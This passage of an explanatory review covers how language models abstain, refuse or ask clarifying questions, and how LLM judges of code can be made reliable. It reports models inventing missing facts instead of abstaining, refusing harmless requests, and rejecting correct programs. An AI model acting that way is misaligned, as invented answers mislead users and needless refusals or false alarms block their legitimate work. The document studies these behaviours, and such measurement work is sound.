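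One study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, and measured how often each abstained when it should. The results ranged from nearly always, on one set of questions with no known answer, to almost never, on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had focused on, and they often invented the missing facts. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems but abstained no more often, and sometimes less. Results for o1 were mixed.

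One possible explanation is that this training rewards definite, checkable answers. Evidence for this comes from the Tülu 3 models, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Abstention fell in the stage that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and similar tasks. But on questions with missing details, abstention had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the model learned from example conversations. The researchers suspect that those conversations included too few such questions.

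A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message, can partly make up for this. When the researchers used one that described when a model should not answer, models abstained more often, with no significant increase in unnecessary abstentions.

#### Newer models

Later research partly confirms these findings. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 instructions for robots, each paired with a picture. Abstention rates ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Within the GPT-5.4 family, size again made little difference, and more reasoning effort lowered the abstention rate. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) and *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) both report that reasoning models may notice that a question can't be answered as given and answer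 anyway. But reasoning doesn't have to reduce abstention, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that abstention improved with a different reward.

Some recent models abstain very often. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on findings from Arctic research, each with the option "I abstain from answering." When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra abstained in at most 0.2% of replies, the two Gemini models in about 6%, the three Claude models in 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra in 63%. All eight used high reasoning effort, so reasoning effort alone doesn't determine how readily a model abstains.

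The researchers then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, which left abstaining as the only correct choice. Abstentions rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. One was ChatGPT Astra, whose abstention rate rose from 63% to about 74%. It abstained on most questions in both versions but distinguished the two only weakly, with a *d′* of about 0.3.

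This test penalizes models that haven't learned the Arctic findings. A model can't detect that the right answer is missing if it hasn't learned that answer, so abstaining on both versions is reasonable. Wilcox and colleagues nevertheless count abstaining as an error whenever the right answer is available.

In Demir's legal test, the passage contained evidence about the right holding. Models chose from five holdings or "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer. Six language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these items. When the correct holding was available, they chose "none of these" in fewer than 8% of items.

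Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items, compared with 38% for the best language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Jev also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the unaltered items. These rates give Jev a *d′* of about 1.2 and Gemini at least 1.7. Gemini was therefore better at recognising when the right holding was missing, and Jev made fewer wrong picks because it abstained more readily.

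### System prompts and safety refusals

For refusals on safety grounds, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated readiness from ability in the same way. They kept the users' requests fixed and varied the system prompt. There were eight kinds of prompt, each with a different priority:

| Kind of prompt | What it tells the model to put first |
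|---|---|
| Answer | Giving a direct, useful answer |
| Refuse | Preventing harm |
| Clarify | Checking what an unclear request means |
| Evidence | Having enough information before answering |
| Hierarchy | Obeying the developer's instructions over the user's |
| Source isolation | Ignoring instructions inside quoted or retrieved text |
| Safe help | Helping with the harmless part of a request |
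| Transform | Analysing or translating a text without obeying it |

Each kind had three levels of explicitness. A vague prompt names only the priority, as in "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit one states when the rule applies, and the most explicit also covers uncertain cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 system prompts.

The researchers tested 13 models. To study refusals, they gave ten of them, all with open weights, 600 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, many of which sounded alarming. In this analysis, the criterion *c* measures how strong the signs of harm must be before a model refuses.

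The average *c*, the threshold for refusing, was 0.302 with prompts to refuse and 0.553 with prompts to answer, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. At a typical *d′*, or ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, of 2.36, a model would refuse 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones with prompts to refuse, compared with 73% and 4% with prompts to answer. The kind of prompt had a much smaller effect on *d′*, which ranged from 2.25 with evidence prompts to 2.46 with answer prompts. Most differences between individual kinds were not significant.

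More explicit prompts also led to more refusals without making models clearly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones:

| System prompt | *c* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.506 | 2.36 |
| Explicit | 0.435 | 2.35 |
| Explicit, with a rule for uncertain cases | 0.363 | 2.41 |

However, models may have refused more because the longer, more explicit prompts told them to, rather than because of the explicitness itself. The vague answer prompts don't mention refusing, but one of the most explicit ones tells the model to refuse a clearly harmful request, and several other kinds of prompt differ in the same way. A more detailed prompt that never mentioned refusal might have had a different effect.

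None of the prompts supplied facts about the person asking, such as whether they owned the system they wanted to test. The experiment shows what happens when a developer changes a model's priorities. Facts about the user's purpose could well improve *d′*, because a model could use them to distinguish two requests with the same wording.

#### Questions instead of refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth also sorted about 2.4 million replies into six classes, counting clarifying questions separately from refusals. System prompts that told models to clarify raised the share of clarifying replies from 32.3% to 47.4%, still less than half. Prompts to refuse raised refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%, and prompts to answer raised direct answers from 43.0% to 49.0%.

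The 32.3% is surprisingly high, given that Su and Cardie's models asked for clarification on fewer than 5% of ambiguous questions. The requests behind the 32.3% were different, and about three quarters of them tested conflicting instructions. The labelling may also explain some of the difference. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply without seeing the request, and at least once it labelled an answer that asked for nothing as a clarifying question.

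One person checked 105 of the labels and agreed with 72 of them, or 68.6%. Agreement was much higher for clarifying questions (14 of 15) and refusals (18 of 21) than for safe help (5 of 27). But all 105 replies came from the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced under 0.5% of the replies in the study. The check is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the labels behind the main percentages are.

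The analysis of refusals covered only 28 to 30 requests for each frontier model because of the cost. The 28 requests that all 13 models received included only eight harmful ones, far too few to compare the models' *d′* reliably. The main finding doesn't depend on the frontier models, since the prompts also moved *c* much more than *d′* in the other ten models.

### What the answer format allows

Whether a judge declines also depends on which replies the prompt allows. In the security test by Shahriar and colleagues, the prompt required a verdict of "YES" or "NO", a confidence of high, medium or low, and a very short explanation. A judge that needed to see the calling code still had to pick a verdict. It could hint at the problem by choosing low confidence, but a count of the verdicts would not show that.

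In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) required models to state in the first line of their answer whether a function was vulnerable or not vulnerable. They tested the models on 1,000 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. GPT-5.2 called both functions vulnerable in 82% of pairs and judged both correctly in 11%. Qwen3-Coder called both not vulnerable in 45% of pairs and both vulnerable in 41%.

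The models may have given some of these matching verdicts because the format ruled out a judgement such as "vulnerable if the caller passes zero". But missing context is unlikely to explain all of them. For six smaller models, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it ranked the vulnerable function above its repaired version in about four fifths of the pairs. The code therefore contained useful information that the verdicts didn't reflect.

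The step that extracts a verdict from a reply can also create one where the model gave none. About 5,200 replies lacked the required line, some because the model had run out of space. When Cichoń and Dmitruk had three other models read these replies, those models answered "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" in all but 0.2% to 0.3% of cases.

#### Adding a "cannot tell" option

The obvious remedy is to let the model decline to judge. An early test on code, in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2023), let a model answer "I don't know" when it was unsure, in the hope that it would do so on programs altered to mislead it. This only partly worked. More detailed measurements come from tests in logic and fact-checking.

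Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added an "Unknown" option to logic questions whose correct answer was always "True" or "False". Three models then chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on, the models got about 66% right. They conclude that the option makes models abstain on questions they can answer.

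That is true of some questions, but guessing alone would get half of them right. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, then

$$k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k) = 0.66$$

so *k* is 0.32. On this estimate, the models knew the answer to about a third of the questions on which they had abstained and would have guessed on the other two thirds. Whether the option does more good than harm then depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

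The extra option had nearly the same effect when the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean". They take this as evidence that having an extra option causes models to abstain, whatever its label. But one model's explanation for choosing "Cerulean" was that it was a placeholder for uncertainty, so models may have chosen it as the only available way to indicate doubt.

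On ordinary multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the "Unknown" option had little effect. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, since GPT-5.4-nano got about half the questions right on the reasoning test LogiQA but chose "Unknown" for just 5.6%. The option's effect on one task is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another, and a code reviewer may not behave like either group.

How the prompt describes the option also matters. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied fact-checking judges on claims with mixed evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a reservation about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, although "conflicting" was available.

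| Options besides "supported" and "refuted" | Mixed claims on which the judge took a side |
|---|---|
| "Not enough information" | over 84% |
| "Not enough information" and "conflicting", with no guidance | 59% to 64% |
| The same, with detailed guidance and three examples of "conflicting" | 21% to 48% |

The first row comes from a baseline test, and the other two come from four newer models. These four models also often took a side when the dataset's label was "not enough evidence", so the problem isn't limited to mixed evidence. Some of these apparent errors may be labeling mistakes in the dataset, because Xu started but did not finish a human check of the "conflicting" labels.

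A judge that rarely uses a neutral option may be right to do so. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of answers and could choose A, B or a tie. It chose a tie in only 3.9% of cases. When it scored the answers separately, thousands of pairs received equal scores even though one answer was better. When it compared those pairs directly, it nearly always picked a winner and was right 78.5% of the time.

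A "cannot tell" option also doesn't show what information was missing. A model that would have replied in free text with a question about 65-year-olds can only choose "cannot tell" from a fixed list, so the tester records another refusal to judge.

### Scoring a reply that contains no verdict

Suppose a benchmark has 100 programs, of which 60 have a clear status and 40 have a status that depends on an unstated policy. One judge always gives a verdict. It gets 57 of the clear programs right and guesses correctly on 20 of the others, so it scores 77%. A second judge also gets 57 of the clear programs right, but it asks about the policy in 36 of the unclear cases and guesses the other four, getting two right. If the benchmark counts questions as errors, this judge scores 59%. If someone answered its questions and it then judged those 36 programs with 95% accuracy, it would score 93%.

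Leaving out replies without a verdict isn't a solution, because a judge could then get a perfect score by answering only the easiest item. A benchmark can instead subtract points for wrong verdicts. If a right verdict earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong verdict loses *w*, then a verdict with probability *p* of being right earns on average

$$p - w(1-p)$$

A judge should give a verdict only if its probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *w*/(1+*w*), where *w* is the penalty for a wrong verdict relative to the credit for a right one. When *w* is 0, as in ordinary accuracy, the judge should always guess. When *w* is 4, it should decline unless it is more than 80% sure. The right value of *w* depends on the consequences of an error, and Demir knows of no measured estimate for legal research. Demir therefore shows results with a wrong citation weighted 1, 5 or 10 times as heavily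 as an unnecessary check by a person.

Some benchmarks deliberately mark any reply without an answer as wrong. One is *JMed48k* (2026), which is based on Japanese medical licensing exams. When the researchers removed the pictures from questions, some GPT-5 models correctly replied that the figure was missing and got no credit. This rule makes sense for measuring exam performance, but the resulting score doesn't show whether a model can recognise missing information.

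Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that safety benchmarks often count clarifying questions as refusals. A model that asks about an ambiguous but harmless request then seems overcautious. If it asks about a harmful request, it seems safe, even if it would have helped after any plausible reply. Their own calculation of *d′* instead counts every clarifying question as a failure to refuse, so a model that asks about a harmful request and would refuse after hearing the reply seems worse at recognising harm. This might partly explain why *d′* was slightly lower when models were prompted to ask clarifying questions.

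Judges that score free text can be inconsistent too. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports an audit of 192 refusals in which 82.8% received the expected score of 1 to 1.5, but 9.4% received 2 or more. Refusals tended to score higher if they recited related facts or named what was missing. The scoring guide also treated questions such as "Are you asking about X or Y?" as attempts to answer. Better instructions can help. The automated judge in *AgentAbstain* (2026) at first overlooked agents that blocked a risky step but completed the safe ones. After the researchers revised the process, the judge disagreed with the majority of three people on only 4 of 200 replies.

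Several benchmarks also check the reason for declining. *Soohak* (2026) includes flawed mathematics problems and gives credit only if the model engages with the flaw rather than just refusing. In *RefusalBench* (2025), a refusal is correct only if the model identifies the right type of problem. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports separately how often a model declines an unanswerable question and how often it also correctly explains what is wrong. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) uses separate criteria for clarifying questions, such as whether the question acknowledges that an instruction could refer to several objects.

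Refusals also complicate measurements of prompt sensitivity. If a judge gives a verdict under one wording and refuses under another, counting the pair as a disagreement would imply that it gave two conflicting verdicts. But counting refusals as verdicts would make a judge that refused everything appear perfectly stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude such pairs from the main score and separately report how often a rewording changes whether the judge gives a verdict at all. Because these exclusions can leave each judge with a different set of items, they also compare judges on the items they all answered.

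The human answers in a benchmark can have the same flaw as the judges' replies. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines items that have more than one correct rating when each person may choose only one. Judges selected for their agreement with such ratings performed 34% worse than those selected by a method that allows for several correct ratings. A person who had to mark the discount function "faulty" or "sound" would be guessing the shop's policy, and judges that made the same guess would score higher on the benchmark.

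## How to ask for a judgement

Suppose the shop's discount starts at 66, and a programmer wants to know whether the discount function is right. The programmer might paste the code under this prompt:

> You are a meticulous senior engineer. One of our new junior developers wrote this function, and a scanner has already flagged it. What is the bug? Explain it and give a fix.

The following prompt is better:

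> This function calculates what a customer pays in our shop. Customers aged 66 or over get 20% off, and everyone else pays the full price. `age` is the customer's age in whole years.
>
> Does the function follow this rule or break it? First give the input most likely to break the rule, the amount the function returns for it and the amount the rule requires. Then choose one reply:
>
> - SOUND: the function follows the rule.
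> - FAULTY: the function breaks the rule. Quote the part it breaks.
> - DEPENDS: the verdict depends on a fact you don't have. Name the fact and give the verdict for each case.
> - QUESTION: you need one fact before you can judge. Ask for it.
> - CANNOT TELL: none of these fits. Say why.

Nobody has tested these two prompts against each other. The evidence for preferring the second comes from separate experiments and varies in strength.

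### What the better prompt changes

The better prompt states the rule, so the judge doesn't have to guess whether 65-year-olds qualify. The best available measurement of the effect of a missing requirement comes from code writing, where leaving one out lowered success on HumanEval by about 12 points. The prompt also says "in whole years" because if `age` could be 65.5, the function would give that customer a discount that the rule doesn't allow. Writing the rule down makes omissions like this easier to notice.

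The better prompt leaves out the developer's experience and the scanner's verdict. In the security test by Shahriar and colleagues, such remarks changed the number of detections by about a fifth, and false alarms rose and fell with detections. The programmer should include any specific finding from the scanner, such as an input that crashes the function, because the judge can check it, which it can't do with the word "flagged" alone.

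True statistics are also better left out of the prompt. Suppose a judge reports a fault in 90% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones, and one program in ten is faulty. Among 100 programs, it will report 9 real faults and 18 false ones, so a third of its reports will be right. The programmer can do this calculation after the verdict. If the prompt gives the rate of faulty programs instead, the judge may overreact to it, as most of Laubrock's post-trained models did.

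"Follow this rule or break it" names both possibilities, unlike "What is the bug?", which presupposes a bug. The labels SOUND and FAULTY also avoid the preference for "No" that Dong and colleagues found in some models. A model could still favour one label, or whichever comes first, so a tester should swap their order in half the runs. Similarly, when a judge compares two texts, Bellibatlu and colleagues present each pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" is right exactly half the time.

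The list of replies lets the judge report missing information. Each option needs a description, because models choose a bare "Unknown" too often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Allowing the judge to ask for clarification may also not be enough. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, clarifying replies stayed between 33% and 35% no matter how explicit the system prompts were, but rose to 47% when the prompts specifically told models to clarify.

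Finally, the poor prompt asks for an explanation and a fix, a combination that nearly tripled GPT-4o's false alarms on HumanEval. The better prompt asks for a test input whatever the verdict, so the request doesn't imply a fault. Jin and Chen recommend that a judge cite the exact clause the code violates, give a concrete counterexample, and separate possible risks from confirmed violations. They didn't test this advice, but it makes a verdict easier to check. For example, the function returns 100 for a price of 100 and an age of 65, as the rule requires. If the judge gives 80 as the required result, the programmer can see at once that the judge got the rule wrong.

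Checking that the explanation supports the verdict is also useful. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for contradictions between the two. In 93% of the 61 contradictions found in GPT-4o's own reviews, it had rejected the code but given reasons why the code was right. Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to do the opposite, and in 88% of its 147 contradictions it had accepted the code but described a defect. Someone who read only those verdicts would have missed the warning.

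#### The same prompt for a trained model

For the loan classifier, a programmer would replace the discount rule with a description of the purpose and the data:

> The bank will use this classifier to decide which new applicants get a loan. Each row is one application, and an applicant can have several rows. The `repaid` column records actual repayments up to 2025. The table contains only people who received a loan. About 80% of them repaid.

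Each sentence is relevant to the verdict. The second points to possible data leakage, and the third shows that the labels aren't just the opinions of former loan officers. The fourth shows that the table doesn't represent all applicants, since nobody knows whether the people the bank turned down would have repaid. The last gives the accuracy the classifier has to beat.

A programmer who doesn't know whether applicants can appear more than once should say in the prompt that nobody has checked. The judge can then make its verdict conditional instead of assuming that each applicant appears only once. We don't yet know how much such a description improves verdicts.

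### Testing the fix before accepting the rejection

Jin and Chen built a filter that tests whether a judge's proposed fix to a program was needed. Only when the judge rejects the program by answering "No" and supplies a fix, the filter runs the original and fixed programs on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

| Original program | Fixed program | What the filter does |
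|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes with the same outputs | Accepts the original, since the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original, since the fix would break it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the judge try again up to twice, then keeps the rejection if the case is still unresolved |

The filter greatly reduced false alarms and let through only slightly more buggy programs. These are averages over the five models, all with the longest prompt:

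| Benchmark | Correct programs rejected, before and after | Buggy programs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8%, 16.3% | 3.7%, 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0%, 28.9% | 4.4%, 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0%, 24.0% | 14.5%, 16.5% |

For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on HumanEval, the error rates imply that the filter raised *d′* from about 2.2 to 3.2. Changing the prompt had moved it by less than 0.3. The filter can help more because running the code supplies evidence that the judge didn't have.

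However, the filter had access to the benchmark's own tests, which largely define what counts as a correct program. A team with such good tests could run them instead of using the judge. The correct programs should all pass these tests, so the remaining false alarms probably came from additional tests that misread the requirement, or from rejections without a usable fix. Jin and Chen didn't measure how well the filter works when GPT-4o's tests are the only ones available, which is when a team would most need it.

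In the discount example, the tests have to include the input that the judge complained about, with the correct output taken from the shop's rule and not from the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects the function and changes `>` to `>=`. If a test checks that a 65-year-old pays the full price, the original passes, the judge's version fails, and the filter rightly accepts the original. If no test covers age 65, both versions pass with the same outputs, and the filter again accepts the original. But without that test, it would also accept the original if the shop's discount started at 65 and the original were faulty.

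### A study with 1,200 calls

A team that wants a judge to block changes automatically needs to know how often the judge's verdicts are wrong and what affects them. The team can get a first answer from a small study.

The team writes 20 short rules like the one for the discount. For each rule, it writes one function that follows the rule and one that breaks it, giving 20 correct functions and 20 faulty ones. Without the correct functions, a judge that called everything faulty would get a perfect score. The version with `>` should be correct in half the pairs and the version with `>=` in the other half, so that the judge can't succeed by preferring one form.

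The judge receives every program with three questions:

- A: "Is this function sound or faulty?"
- B: "Is this function correct, or does it have a fault?"
- C: "Find the fault in this function."

All three come with the same list of permitted replies. The team sends each combination five times with the rule and five times without it, which makes 40 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,200 calls.

The results below are invented. Every row covers 20 programs with five repeats, so the counts are also percentages.

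| Rule | Question | Programs | Fault reported | No fault found | Conditional verdict | Clarifying question | Declined | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given | A | Faulty | 88 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Given | A | Sound | 14 | 82 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Given | B | Faulty | 87 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Given | B | Sound | 15 | 81 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Given | C | Faulty | 95 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
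| Given | C | Sound | 34 | 63 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Withheld | A | Faulty | 36 | 30 | 20 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Withheld | A | Sound | 33 | 33 | 20 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Withheld | B | Faulty | 30 | 36 | 19 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Withheld | B | Sound | 28 | 38 | 19 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Withheld | C | Faulty | 71 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Withheld | C | Sound | 68 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Different comparisons answer different questions:

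| What the team wants to know | What to compare |
|---|---|
| How steady is the judge? | The five replies to each identical prompt |
| Does harmless rewording change verdicts? | A with B, program by program, after allowing for the changes between repeats |
| Does presupposing a fault cause false alarms? | A with C on the sound programs, with the rule given |
| Does the rule help the judge tell faulty programs from sound ones? | *d′* for A with the rule and without it |
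| Does wording matter more when the rule is missing? | The change from A to C with the rule, and the same change without it |
| Does the judge notice that the rule is missing? | Conditional verdicts and clarifying questions with the rule and without it |

In the invented results, the wording "Find the fault" raises the false-alarm rate from 14% to 34% even when the judge is given the rule, so guessing a different rule can't fully explain the increase. The judge's *d′* hardly changes, from 2.2 to 2.0, while its criterion falls from −0.05 to −0.60. Without the rule, *d′* is close to zero for question A, but this doesn't show that the judge is poor, because the code alone doesn't show which programs are faulty.

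The wording "find the fault" raises the false-alarm rate by 20 percentage points with the rule and 35 without it, which suggests that wording matters more when the rule is missing. The gap is proportionally smaller when measured with the *z* function, where the increases are 0.66 and 0.90, because the same shift in the criterion changes a rate near zero by fewer percentage points.

#### How much 100 replies are worth

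The 100 replies in a row come from only 20 programs. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same program reveals nothing more in five runs than in one. If *n* is the number of programs, *k* the number of repeats and *ρ* the correlation between repeats on the same program, the replies are worth

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, 100 replies are worth about 24. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole items, together with all the replies to each item.

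They also calculate the smallest effect each test could reliably detect, about 2.8 standard errors. In 36 of the 87 combinations of judge and task they interpret, the estimated effect was smaller than this, so those results neither show an effect nor rule one out. Those tests had 130 to 250 items each. Suppose the study uses 20 sound programs, and the change in false alarms from A to C has a standard deviation of 30 points between programs. The standard error is then 6.7 points, and the smallest detectable change is about 19 points. The study could only just detect the rise from 14% to 34%, and couldn't distinguish a rise of 20 points from one of 35. Using 80 sound programs would halve the standard error, but more repeats would hardly reduce it.

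Because every program is paired with every question, the team can also compare the questions. JudgeSense doesn't allow this, because a template that looks unstable there may just have been paired with harder items. A statistical method called a mixed model can estimate variation between items separately from other variation. In its report AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST applied this method to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression.

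#### Whether several wordings cost too much

Making 1,200 calls to judge 40 short programs costs $12 at one cent per call, probably less than the cost of the time spent writing the programs. But if the judge is an agent that searches a whole project at $5 a run, 1,200 runs cost $6,000, which is a serious objection to using so many.

In that case, the team should cut repeats before it cuts wordings. Suppose rewording the prompt shifts the judge's false-alarm rate with a standard deviation of 6 points. With one wording, that uncertainty stays at 6 points however often the team repeats the prompt. With three wordings, it falls to 3.5 points. With 15 wordings used once each, it falls to 1.5 points, for the same number of calls as three wordings used five times each. The team still needs some repeats to separate the effect of wording from randomness. If a pilot run shows that the judge nearly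 always gives the same verdict when a prompt is repeated, two repeats are enough, and the study shrinks to 480 calls.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends trying a small run first. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. The guidance advises evaluators to run several trials per item and weigh the number of trials against the budget. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

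### Scoring a judge that asks

In the study above, the exchange ends when the judge asks a clarifying question. To test whether asking leads to better verdicts, a team needs a way to answer the question, and the simplest is a scripted user. For each rule, the team writes down the missing fact, such as "The discount starts at 66." A program or a second model checks whether the judge's question calls for that fact and, if so, sends the prepared sentence. If the judge asks about anything else, the scripted user replies "I don't know." If the judge asks "Could you provide more context?", the scripted user replies "What do you need to know?", which doesn't reveal the missing fact.

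A language model that plays the user freely can handle a wider range of questions, but it may reveal too much or give the wrong fact, as the small model did in one test of CIGAsk. The team should therefore read a sample of the conversations before trusting the scores.

The score has to reward good verdicts and also take account of the user's time. For example, a right verdict could earn 1 point, a wrong one could lose 1, and each question could cost a fixed amount. The following invented results cover 40 prompts, 20 with the rule and 20 without:

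| Judge | Questions | Right | Wrong | Score if a question costs 0.1 | Score if a question costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 29 | 11 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Always asks | 40 | 38 | 2 | 32.0 | 24.0 |
| Asks mainly when the rule is missing | 18 | 36 | 4 | 30.2 | 26.6 |

Each question a judge asks carries a penalty, so asking raises its score only if the answer improves the verdict enough to make up for it. The judge that always asks scores higher than the selective judge if the penalty is below about 0.18 points per question, and lower if it is above. The team should set the penalty before it sees the results, based on who will answer. A programmer already in the conversation can reply in seconds, but a question asked at night may delay a release until morning.

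The team should also report how many of the missing facts each judge obtained, because a single score doesn't show when a judge asked the right question and then misused the answer. A conditional verdict can count as right if it names the missing fact and gives the correct judgement for both cases. Unlike a question, it doesn't require the user to answer anything.

Two comparisons help to interpret the scores. In the first, the user answers every question with "I don't know." If the verdicts still improve, the improvement came from the judge looking at the program again, not from the answer. In the second, the prompt contains the rule. Suppose a judge that can't ask questions gets 10 of 20 programs right without the rule and 19 with it. If it gets 17 right without the rule when it can ask, its questions have recovered seven of the nine correct verdicts lost by leaving the rule out.

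### When to use the best prompt

To test whether a model could help an attacker find security holes, the tester should look for the best possible prompt, because an attacker can do the same. To find out how often the shop's programmers will get a right verdict, the tester should use prompts like those the programmers write. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly advises evaluators to score replies the same way for every model, but to let the purpose of the test determine how strictly they standardise the prompts.

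METR (2024), an organisation that tests how well AI models carry out tasks on their own, gives advice on measuring the upper limit of what a model can do. METR recommends that evaluators use the best-performing setup and correct "spurious" failures, which a little training or a bug fix would remove. Examples include a model that asks for clarification when no human is available, or waits for approval before it continues. The evaluator can fix the problem and run the task again, or count the run as a success.

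METR also treats ambiguous instructions as a bug in the task if the model gets a low score for following a reasonable reading of them. Scores that vary widely between runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, can be a sign of this.

These corrections make sense when measuring what a model can do. In a reliability test, they would remove the behaviour under study, since real users write ambiguous requests and a pipeline stalls when a judge waits for an answer. METR's recommendations date from March 2024, and it describes them as informed guesses that it hasn't confirmed by experiment.

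The UK AI Security Institute also aims to measure the upper limit of a model's capability. Its protocol calls for a baseline, a pilot study and precautions against data leakage, and its researchers report both failed and successful attempts to improve a model's performance. It points to research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Elicitation involves more than prompts. In a 2026 post, the institute showed that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changed its measured capability, so a test with the best prompt and a low compute limit can still underestimate a model.

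#### Whether the best prompt misleads ordinary users

A tester who tries 20 prompts and reports the best result may lead ordinary users to expect too much. That result is likely to be partly luck, and even a prompt that really is better won't help users who never write it.

Evaluators can correct for luck by testing the winning prompt on new items. The network's guidance calls skipping this test one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts, and keeping 20% to 30% unseen until the final test. With 40 programs, that would leave 8 to 12 for the final test, far too few for a useful error rate. The guidance says the number of items matters more than the percentages, so a team with a small set should write new programs for the final test.

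Testing on new items doesn't remove the difference in scores between expert and ordinary prompts. The tester should therefore report the best prompt's score as an estimate of capability, and the median and worst scores over a set of typical prompts as an estimate of reliability. Testers should collect the typical prompts from users where they can, since prompts that testers write are probably clearer than average. But if a company builds a judge with a fixed prompt into its software, that prompt is the typical one. The company can tune it as much as it likes, and the score on new programs is what its users can expect, provided they describe each program's purpose as well as it was described in the test.

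#### Standards for reliability tests

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The network's guidance, published in July, builds on this draft. A more general NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), presents a four-stage method for organisations that want to design a test around their own objectives, as the team in the example does.

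Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft gives reliability too little weight. The draft discusses sensitivity to prompts, but treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Princeton's own evaluations use five runs per task, along with reworded instructions, and have covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. The agents often handled technical failures such as timeouts well, but could fail when an instruction was merely reworded. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

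Repeated runs also show whether judges with the same accuracy make consistent errors. If two judges are each right 70% of the time, one may always fail on the same 30% of programs, while the other fails on different programs in every run. A team can send the programs the first judge gets wrong to a person, but it can't tell in advance where the second will fail. The researchers add that 90% accuracy may be enough if a person reviews the results, but too low for a system that acts alone.

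How a tester combines repeated runs can change the result as much as the prompt does. Suppose a judge has a 40% chance of finding a particular fault in any one run. Its average score over many runs is 40%, but over a set of five runs it succeeds 92% of the time if at least one run must find the fault, and 32% of the time if a majority must. The 92% is relevant to an attacker, who can try repeatedly and test each suspected fault. A code reviewer who uses the same rule gets more false alarms, because a judge that wrongly rejects a sound program in 20% of single runs will do so at least once in five runs 67% of the time.
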